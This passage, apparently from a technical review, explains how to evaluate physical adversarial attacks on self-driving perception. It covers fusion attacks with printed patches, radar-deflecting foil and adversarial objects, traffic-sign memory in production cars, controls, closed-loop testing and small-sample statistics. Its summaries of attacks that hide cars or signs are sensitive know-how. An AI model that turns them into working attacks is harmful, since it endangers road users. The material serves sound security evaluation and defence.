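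The physical evidence is weaker. A LiDAR model missed a full-size printed cube in 107 of 108 frames, compared with 15 of 99 for a plain box, but this test didn't use a camera. To test both sensors, Cao and colleagues printed an adversarial cone at 15% of full size, placed it about 45 centimetres from a phone and a LiDAR, and digitally enlarged the point cloud. Both models missed it at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected a normal cone at 19. At that scale, a shift of 2 centimetres shrinks to 3 millimetres, which a typical LiDAR can't measure at a single point, so the LiDAR half of this result is hard to interpret.

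Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, added radar. They used small boards with a printed patch for the camera and metal foil that deflects the radar signal. The board itself adds or blocks LiDAR points. They minimised

$$M_{camera}+M_{lidar}+M_{radar}+\alpha N+\beta A$$

where the three $M$ terms are the detection confidences, $N$ is the number of boards and $A$ their total area. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ favour fewer and smaller boards, which people are less likely to notice. The radar in this system has no neural network, so its confidence depends on how far the echo exceeds the CFAR threshold.

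Zhu and colleagues varied one property at a time in 100 scenes to find out which sensors each property affects. The table shows the average difference between the highest and lowest confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. They didn't measure the effect of colour on the camera because earlier work had already shown it to be large.

| Property | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
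| Size | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Orientation | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Colour | large | none | none |

This makes the joint problem easier. The method first finds positions that work for all three sensors. It can then adjust the tilt for the radar and the colours for the camera, and each adjustment has little effect on the other two sensors.

In the road test, drones held two boards, about a quarter of a square metre in total, near a stationary car. A test vehicle with all three sensors approached from 30 metres away to 5 metres. Without the boards, the camera detected the car in 99% of frames, the LiDAR in 97% and the radar in all of them. With the boards, the figures were 7%, 4% and zero. At least one sensor detected the car in 10% of these frames, all within 15 metres. Boards disguised as an advertisement and a roof sign on the car worked about as well.

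Zhu and colleagues knew the models and had prepared the boards for that road and that car. They report no road test with plain boards as a control, but in simulation, randomly positioned boards hid a car in only 1% of scenes, even with optimised colours and tilts. Covering part of the car therefore doesn't by itself explain the effect.

### When fusion helps

Suppose an attack makes a camera miss a pedestrian in 90% of frames, while an unaffected radar misses the same pedestrian in 10%, independently of the camera. The vehicle then misses the pedestrian in 9% of frames if it accepts a detection from either sensor, and in 91% if it requires detections from both.

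Requiring sensors to agree works better against attacks that create false objects. If an attack creates a false car in 90% of camera frames and the radar independently reports a matching one in 1%, a vehicle that accepts a detection from either sensor reports the false car in about 90% of frames. A vehicle that requires both sensors to agree reports it in 0.9%. Neither rule protects against both false objects and the hiding of real ones.

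In a simulation, Zhu and colleagues tested an older type of adversarial object, which sits on a car's roof and targets only camera and LiDAR. The camera missed the car in 99% of scenes and the LiDAR missed it in about half, but the radar always detected it. Because the fused system accepted a detection from any sensor, it never missed the car.

Many systems combine data from several sensors before detection is finished. In feature-level fusion, a neural network combines intermediate data from each sensor. In cascaded fusion, one sensor proposes regions and the software examines the other sensors' data there. Such systems can depend mostly on one sensor. Zhu and colleagues manipulated one sensor at a time and compared how much the final confidence changed. In WBFusion, which combines finished detections, the LiDAR accounted for 37% of the change, the camera for 35% and the radar for 28%. CRFNet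 and RRPN both combine a camera with a radar, but the camera accounted for 77% of the change in CRFNet and the radar for 99% in RRPN. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a list of sensors which one an attacker has to fool.

Attacking the camera alone may also be enough, although researchers consider it less important than LiDAR in models that combine the two. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked such models through the camera, which is also cheaper to attack. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) reports adversarial 3D objects that work against both camera and camera-LiDAR detectors and were designed using only the detectors' confidence scores.

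### Camera-radar fusion on recorded drives

Zhou, Wu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), tested five fusion models on altered recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Two of the models detect objects, and three estimate distances across the image. The researchers altered one sensor's data at a time. Their eight camera perturbations were three ordinary kinds of blur, four kinds of motion blur and the distortion from an additional lens. For the radar, they falsified the distances of points, removed points or added false ones.

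The table shows the change at the strongest setting, measured in mean average precision for the detectors (RADIANT and CRN) and in average distance error for the other models.

| Model | Vertical motion blur | Additional lens | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 70% of radar points removed | 50% false points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | −25% | −26% | −4% | −3% | −2% |
| CRN | −25% | −23% | −8% | −3% | −7% |
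| RC-PDA | +175% | +111% | +21% | +4% | +2% |
| Cam&mmWave | +412% | +280% | +13% | +3% | +2% |
| DORN | +333% | +76% | +17% | +2% | +1% |

(Zhou and colleagues list two sets of camera results for RC-PDA. These are from the set with the smaller error on unaltered images.)

The smallest radar effects may be due to chance, because both detectors scored slightly better with only 10% false points added than on the unaltered data.

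Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between the sensors to how these models use radar. The detectors typically propose objects from the camera image and keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This discards many false points, but it also means that radar can do little to recover an object the camera has missed.

The drops of about 25% may understate the camera's importance. Seven of the eight camera perturbations lowered RADIANT's score from 0.363 to between 0.270 and 0.272. Zhou and colleagues altered only the images from the front camera, one of six on the nuScenes cars. If the score covers all six, the remaining 0.27 may come mostly from the other five, and the detector may have missed nearly everything in front of the car.

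Recorded data also leave out much of a real attack. The software altered finished images and point clouds, so the perturbations never passed through a lens, an exposure control or a radar's detection threshold. Removing 70% of all radar points is different from removing every point on one pedestrian, which is what an attacker would want. The perturbations also have no common scale, so a strong blur and a 200% distance error may take very different amounts of effort to produce. If an attack makes a real car brake late, its next frames change, but recorded frames stay the same.

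As a defence, Zhou and colleagues propose that the vehicle check whether its sensors agree and rely less on the one that seems unreliable. If the camera places an object at distance $d_c$ and the radar at $d_r$, with uncertainties $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$, the disagreement is

$$e=\frac{|d_c-d_r|}{\sigma_c+\sigma_r}$$

If one sensor measures 20 metres with an uncertainty of 1 metre and another measures 30 metres with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres, $e$ is 6.7, so the two measurements clearly conflict. The paper doesn't test this defence. A conflict doesn't show which sensor is wrong, although a prediction from earlier frames may help. The check also can't detect a successful attack on all the sensors, because sensors that all miss the same car agree.

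### Detections over several frames

In the CFAR example, an attack reduced the radar's detection of a target to 33% of frames. If the frames are independent, the probability of at least one detection in $n$ frames is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

where $p$ is the probability for one frame. For five frames, this gives 1 − 0.67⁵, or 87%.

Treating the frames as independent is reasonable if the echo's strength changes randomly from frame to frame. But a tilted board in front of a stationary car changes little between frames, so a radar that misses the car once will probably miss it again. In the extreme case, the radar detects a third of such cars in every frame and never detects the others, so the probability of detecting a car is still 33% after five frames.

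A single detection may also not be enough. Tracking software links detections of the same object across frames and often ignores isolated ones, because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of frames. If a false object appears in 1% of frames independently, it has about a 5% chance of appearing at least once in five frames, but only about a 0.001% chance of appearing at least three times.

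The table compares three rules for accepting a real object that the radar detects in 33% of frames on average. The middle column shows the results if the radar detects the object in 60% of frames during half of all approaches and in 6% during the other half.

| Detections needed in five frames | Independent frames | Varies between approaches | All frames or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 87% | 63% | 33% |
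| At least 2 | 53% | 47% | 33% |
| At least 3 | 20% | 34% | 33% |

Correlation across frames makes a single detection less likely but three detections more likely. An evaluator therefore needs to know the tracker's rule and the sequence of detections and misses in each approach, as well as the average detection rate. The car also keeps moving while the tracker waits for more detections. At 72 km/h and ten frames per second, it travels 10 metres in five frames.

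In the road test by Zhu and colleagues, at least one sensor detected the car in 24% of frames between 10 and 5 metres. If frames were independent and a tracker required detections in at least three of five frames, it would accept the car only about 9% of the time. Apollo's tracking also requires repeated detections. When Zhu and colleagues fed their results into Apollo, Apollo failed to stop the vehicle in time in both scenes.

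A tracker usually keeps an object it has accepted for a short time, even if the next frames contain no detection. This helps an attacker who creates a false object, but a hiding attack that starts after the tracker has accepted the real object must outlast this period. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe a false LiDAR object that is too far away to cause hard braking by itself. If the object moves, prediction software can extend its path to a point close to the vehicle, which then brakes. The researchers inferred this sequence from published attacks and did not measure it. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark that simulates LiDAR injection and removal on whole driving sequences, includes detectors that use several successive scans.

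### Cars that remember traffic signs

Some production cars retain a detection for much longer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four recent cars from popular brands. They recreated three published sticker attacks and optimised the stickers on two public detectors, since the car makers don't disclose their own. Then they drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

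In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, the car recognised the sign in all three runs. The other two combinations, both involving the same car, hid the stop sign in all three runs, so the overall attack success rate was 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to models they weren't optimised against.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory is a major reason. They showed each car a sign for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a minute, whereas ordinary tracking typically drops an object within 3 seconds. The signs were put up only for the test, so the cars can't have taken them from a map.

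With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work during the whole approach, because the car needs to recognise the sign only once. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. Wang and colleagues express the two success rates as

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)},\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{d/(nvt)}$$

SysHA is the success rate of hiding attacks, and SysAA is the success rate of appearing attacks. The approach to the sign is divided into $n$ segments, and $f_i$ is the attack's average success per frame in segment $i$. The car has $d/(vt)$ opportunities to memorise the sign, where $d$ is the distance from which it can detect the sign, $v$ is its speed and $t$ is the time it needs to memorise the sign. At 15 metres per second, with a detection distance of 30 metres and a memorisation time of half a second, the car has four opportunities. A hiding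 attack must work at all four, so one that works in 80% of frames throughout succeeds in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of approaches. A false sign needs to be memorised only once, so one that the detector reports in 20% of frames succeeds in 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of approaches.

Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to the attacks they had recreated, using printed signs and research detectors. With white-box access, the three hiding attacks worked in 57%, 87% and 48% of frames on average, but their system-level rates were 7%, 45% and 5%. A version of the second attack that creates false stop signs worked in only about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but its system-level rate was 88%.

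The memory also changes which improvements are worthwhile for an attacker. In another false-sign attack, combining a short-distance and a long-distance pattern on one sign raised the success rate from below 70% of frames to above 80%, but the system-level rate rose only from 98% to 100%.

These formulas assume the opportunities are independent, so they have the same correlation problem as the radar example. If a sticker works in every frame of some approaches and in no frames of the others, a hiding attack that works in 80% of all frames still succeeds in about 80% of approaches.

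The results from the four cars also fit the explanation only partly. The one car without a lasting memory resisted every attack, and the car that missed the altered stop signs has a lasting memory for stop signs. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones may explain many of the failed attacks. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the prediction that false signs are easier to create still needs a test on a production system.

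## Testing the effect on real sensors

Before the first recording, the evaluator should write down a claim specific enough for the test to disprove. For the pedestrian's board, the claim might be "With this print, this detector misses a standing adult in at least half of all approaches between 40 and 15 metres, in daylight, through this camera at its factory settings." The evaluator should also note the detector's version and confidence threshold, the sensor's firmware and settings, and what counts as a success. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to choose the definition of success that gives the best number.

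An attack can fail when repeated because the original paper left out conditions it needs. In *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness*, Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat 12 known attacks on the sensors of drones and similar vehicles, and six failed. The researchers then searched for the conditions each attack needed and found an average of 4.4 per attack, many of which the original papers had not reported. Once they met these conditions and tuned the attacks, 11 of the 12 worked. The targets were mostly satellite navigation, motion and magnetic sensors, so the numbers don't carry over to LiDAR or radar. Still, an evaluator whose first attempt fails should check the attack's settings before declaring a sensor safe.

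### Clean object, control and adversarial version

At every position, the evaluator records the scene once with the clean object, once with a control and once with the adversarial version. For a printed patch, the control is a random pattern of the same size on the same material. For a shaped object, it is a plain box or sphere, and for a transmitter, it is a signal of the same power without the designed pattern. The evaluator should randomize the order at each position, because otherwise a slow change in the light could affect one version more than the others.

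Bagley and colleagues used screens and cardboard figures to test adversarial patches physically, with random noise and plain black as controls. They used six figures, distances from 2 to 9 metres, and viewing angles up to 45 degrees to the side and 20 degrees up or down.

Their digital results show how much a random-noise control can matter. AdvPatch reduced the detector DETR's average precision from 100 to 51, while random noise reduced it to 78, nearly half as large a drop. For the detector YOLOv2, AdvPatch caused a 75-point drop and random noise only an 8-point drop.

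Yuan and Zhang define "attack gain" as the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it, over all views. If a detector misses a person in 20 of 100 views with no board, 30 with a random board and 80 with the adversarial board, the gain is 60 percentage points over the clean scene and 50 over the random board. The second figure better measures what the adversarial design contributes.

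### Varying the conditions

The evaluator starts from a condition in which the attack works, then changes one variable at a time, such as exposure, distance or focus. The camera's automatic settings have to be off, because automatic exposure also changes the gain and motion blur.

Yuan and Zhang's AdvScene tests how the viewing position affects an adversarial patch. It reconstructs a real scene in 3D from ordinary photographs, adds a patch optimised for one view, and renders the scene from other views. It varies nine settings separately: three camera rotations, the camera's distance and two angles relative to the object, the zoom, and two shifts of the image. Each setting has 91 values and there are three noise variants, giving 2,457 images per scene. Yuan and Zhang used 59 scenes with a central object and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs.

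The attack succeeded most often near the original view and less often as the camera moved away in most directions, though rolling the camera made little difference. In the driving scenes, success fell unevenly because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. A patch optimised on a book in one scene produced the attacker's label on books in other scenes hardly more often than no patch did. An evaluator who tests a patch only where it was designed therefore learns little about how it will perform elsewhere, at least for attacks that aim at a particular wrong label.

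Across all the matched photographs, AdvScene's renderings gave nearly the same success rate as the real images (46.0% against 45.3%), but they overestimated it beyond 3 metres. At those distances, the rendered rate was 42% against a real 25% for nearly head-on views, and 35% against 20% for views 15 to 45 degrees to the side. Drivers usually see roadside signs from more than 3 metres away. The photographs also tested a classifier, while the driving scenes tested whether signs disappeared from detectors. AdvScene is therefore better suited to finding conditions worth testing on the road than to predicting the success rate there.

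Effects that each leave an adversarial pattern visible can erase it when combined. Suppose a pattern repeats every 6 pixels and vibration smears the image by 3 pixels. About 64% of the contrast survives. At twice the distance, the pattern repeats every 3 pixels, and the camera can still record it if there is no vibration. With the same vibration, the smear covers exactly one repeat and the contrast falls to zero. Testing every combination of conditions is impractical, since nine settings with three values each give 19,683 combinations. The evaluator can instead test conditions that occur together in use, such as darkness with a long exposure, and add a random sample of the remaining combinations.

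The next step is to repeat the test on a sensor that wasn't used to design the attack. Testing a second unit of the same model shows whether the effect depends on one lens or calibration. A different model is a harder test, since AdvPatch's success ranged from 35% to zero across the six cameras described earlier. Testing a fresh print as well avoids basing every result on a single printed copy.

### Finding the stage where an effect disappears

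An evaluator can rarely tell from the final image or point cloud why an attack failed, so they should keep the earliest data the sensor provides, along with the sensor's settings.

| Data to keep | If the pattern or signal is already missing | If it is present here but missing later |
|---|---|---|
| RAW image | print, light, lens, exposure or motion | ISP or compression |
| LiDAR waveform | weak echo, or no beam on the feature | peak finding or pulse checks |
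| Radar samples | weak reflection, cancellation or mistimed signal | detection threshold or reduction to points |

If the pattern looks intact in the model's input but the attack still fails, the evaluator can paste the digital pattern into the clean photograph at the same place and size. If the pasted pattern also fails, the design doesn't suit the scene. If it works, printing or sensing has removed something the attack needs, even if a person can't see the difference.

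Kühr and colleagues offer an open camera testbed that costs about $70. It consists of a Raspberry Pi 4 and a wide-angle camera module, and its software can change the processing settings on the sensor chip and in the ISP. Each measurement saves the settings, along with the RAW image and the processed JPEG from a single exposure, so movement or changing light can't explain a difference between the two images.

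A second program compares two RAW images or two processed ones, pixel by pixel and with histograms. It can't subtract a RAW image from a processed one, because they represent colour differently. A third program runs an object detector on either type, and only demosaics the RAW images first. If the detector misses the pedestrian in the RAW version but detects them in the processed JPEG, the processing has probably weakened the attack. The clean scene has to go through the same comparison, since detectors are usually trained on processed images and may do worse on RAW ones even without an attack.

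Kühr and colleagues demonstrated the testbed with a stop sign 10 metres away and a laser rangefinder just below it, pointing into the camera. The detector's score for the sign was 0.9996 without the laser. With the laser on, the detector missed the sign, but detected it again with a score of 0.99 once the researchers switched on high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. The histograms show fewer saturated pixels with HDR, especially in green and blue, which may explain the recovery.

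But HDR didn't correct every error. With the laser on, the detector mistook a building for a train both without HDR (score 0.99) and with it (0.97). The demonstration compares single images, and HDR mode also halves the image's width and height, according to the testbed's specification, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of HDR. A fair test would shrink the non-HDR image to the same size and repeat both conditions many times. The camera module also isn't a car part, although the standard connector accepts other sensors.

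### From recorded data to a moving car

*AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on driving systems, calls tests on recorded data open-loop. In a closed-loop test, the system's decisions immediately affect the vehicle and so the next frame. Each kind of test answers a different question:

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | whether a given change in the data changes the model's output, over thousands of frames | whether a real object would cause that change, and how the vehicle would react |
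| Simulation | how tracking, planning and braking respond, including in crashes | whether a real sensor would record what the simulator renders |
| Bench test | what one real sensor records of a real object under controlled conditions | traffic, road vibration and the vehicle's reaction |
| Road test | whether a complete vehicle reacts at that place and time | rare conditions, other places and other vehicles |

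Some platforms combine these. *MetAdv* (2025), for example, connects a driving simulator to real hardware and vehicles.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how well results on recorded data predict what a real car does. They used 72 artificial disturbances, such as blur, fog and missing LiDAR points, at several strengths and in three stages:

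1. They applied each disturbance to a 128-second recording with 3,840 images and 640 point clouds, and measured the change in the output.
2. They replayed recordings on the car's own hardware to check that the software could add the disturbance in time, within 33 milliseconds for an image and 200 for a point cloud.
3. They added the disturbances that passed to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat, which drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars.

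One driving system steered directly from camera images. The other detected obstacles with LiDAR and planned a path around them.

Results on the recordings predicted failures on the street only moderately well. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the disturbances in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation with the failure rate on the street was 0.56 for steering error on recorded images and 0.40 for the share of lost LiDAR detections (95% interval 0.16 to 0.61).

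Two LiDAR disturbances show how much results on the recording can differ from results in the drives. Randomly thinning the point cloud removed about a quarter of the detections in the recording, yet the car completed the route at the strongest setting. Impulse noise, which displaces scattered points, removed less than 4% of the detections, but the car failed at all three strengths. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw parked vehicles briefly vanish and reappear during the drives. They suspect that even short gaps like these, which an average over frames hides, can cause a collision.

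They also compared the five worst settings in each ranking. For the camera, none of the five settings with the largest steering error were among the five with the highest failure rate. This is weak evidence that the rankings disagree, because the street tests comprised 119 runs, roughly one per setting, so most failure rates must be 0 or 100% and many settings tie for worst.

The study tested ordinary disturbances rather than physical adversarial examples. Its software added them to the sensor data after capture, and the tests used one car on one street, where the camera system had also been trained. But the same gap could exist between a patch's results on recorded images and its effect on a car. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) had already argued for measuring collisions and similar outcomes with tracking, planning and control in place.

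A first closed-loop test can use a small car instead of a full-size one. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested five attacks on small research cars moving at 1 to 2 metres per second. Each run lasted 13 seconds, with the attack starting after five, while software logged the steering, processing time and frame rate. The first five seconds are a baseline for each run, but the car is further along the track when the attack begins, so the evaluator also needs runs over that same stretch without an attack. Only one attack, which projected false lane lines, reached the system through the camera. The others altered or delayed data inside the system.

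Testing on a real car requires a closed site, low speed, a safety driver who can brake at any time, and soft targets such as the inflatable car that Sato and colleagues used. Any lasers must be eye-safe for everyone nearby. The evaluator also needs to test more than one car, because results can differ between them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving, but five years later Wang and colleagues found that most of the attacks they tried failed on four other cars.

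### How much a success rate can prove

A success in 19 of 20 trials is a rate of 95%, but the true rate could be a good deal lower. The textbook interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, runs from 85% to an impossible 105% here, and for 0 in 20 it has no width at all. The Wilson interval works better for small samples:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

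Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of trials and $z$ = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Independent trials | 95% observed | 50% observed | 0% observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76–99% | 30–70% | 0–16% |
| 100 | 89–98% | 40–60% | 0–4% |
| 400 | 92–97% | 45–55% | 0–1% |

So an attack that never worked in 20 trials could still work about one time in six.

Small samples can be enough to show an effect when the difference is large. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained their camera system on disturbed images and drove both the original and retrained versions through real mud, raindrops, glare and wet roads. The retrained version completed all 12 runs, while the original completed only one of 12. The Wilson intervals for these completion rates are 76–100% and 1–35%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

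These intervals assume that the trials are independent, and pictures from one session are not. They have the same light, the same print and nearly the same pose. With $m$ pictures per session and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, $n$ pictures are worth only about

$$n_{eff}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Wei and colleagues took their 20 pictures per camera in four sessions of five. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the 20 pictures would be worth about seven. The interval for 19 in 20 would widen to 57–100%, and 0 in 20 would allow up to 37%. If the pictures in a session always agreed, there would really be four observations, and even a rate of zero would allow up to 49%. Nobody has published the correlation for these pictures, so the true uncertainty is unknown, but it is larger than the table suggests.

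Correlation between pictures also affects the comparison between cameras. AdvPatch succeeded seven times on the Canon and never on the iPhone. The intervals for the two success rates don't overlap if the pictures are independent (18–57% and 0–16%), but they do if $\rho$ is 0.5 (11–70% and 0–37%). A difference between the cameras is still the more likely explanation, but it is less certain if the pictures are correlated.

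Twenty sessions with one picture each are more informative than four sessions with five, because extra pictures from the same session add little. Similarly, a video of one approach is closer to a single trial than to hundreds. Closed-loop tests also need repeated runs, because the outcome can vary. On a wet road, three runs with Lambertenghi and colleagues' original camera system ended in a road departure, a collision and a completed route.

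Pairing the recordings by scene makes better use of a small sample. Suppose the adversarial board works in 12 of 20 independent scenes and the random board in 6. The separate intervals, 39–78% and 15–52%, overlap and leave the difference in doubt, but they ignore which scenes each board worked in. If the adversarial board worked in all six scenes where the random one did, then only the adversarial board worked in another six, and only the random board worked in none. If both were equally effective, the probability that all six differing scenes would favor the same board would be $2 \times 0.5^6$, or about 3%.

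### Signs of a weak claim

Four omissions should make a reader cautious:

- There is no control pattern. The detector may have missed the person because something covered them, or because they were far away.
- All the results come from one camera. They may depend on its lens, exposure or processing, and a list of several detectors doesn't make up for this.
- The study reports only selected distances. In Bagley and colleagues' tests, the effect generally weakened with distance but jumped up sharply at some points, so a single well-chosen distance can make a patch look much better than it is. Unreported tests have the same effect. The same researchers say openly that they left out their physical results on unfamiliar detectors because these were too poor.
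- The study counts success in single frames. A striking picture shows only that the detector failed once. The reader needs the number of separate approaches and the longest gap in each.
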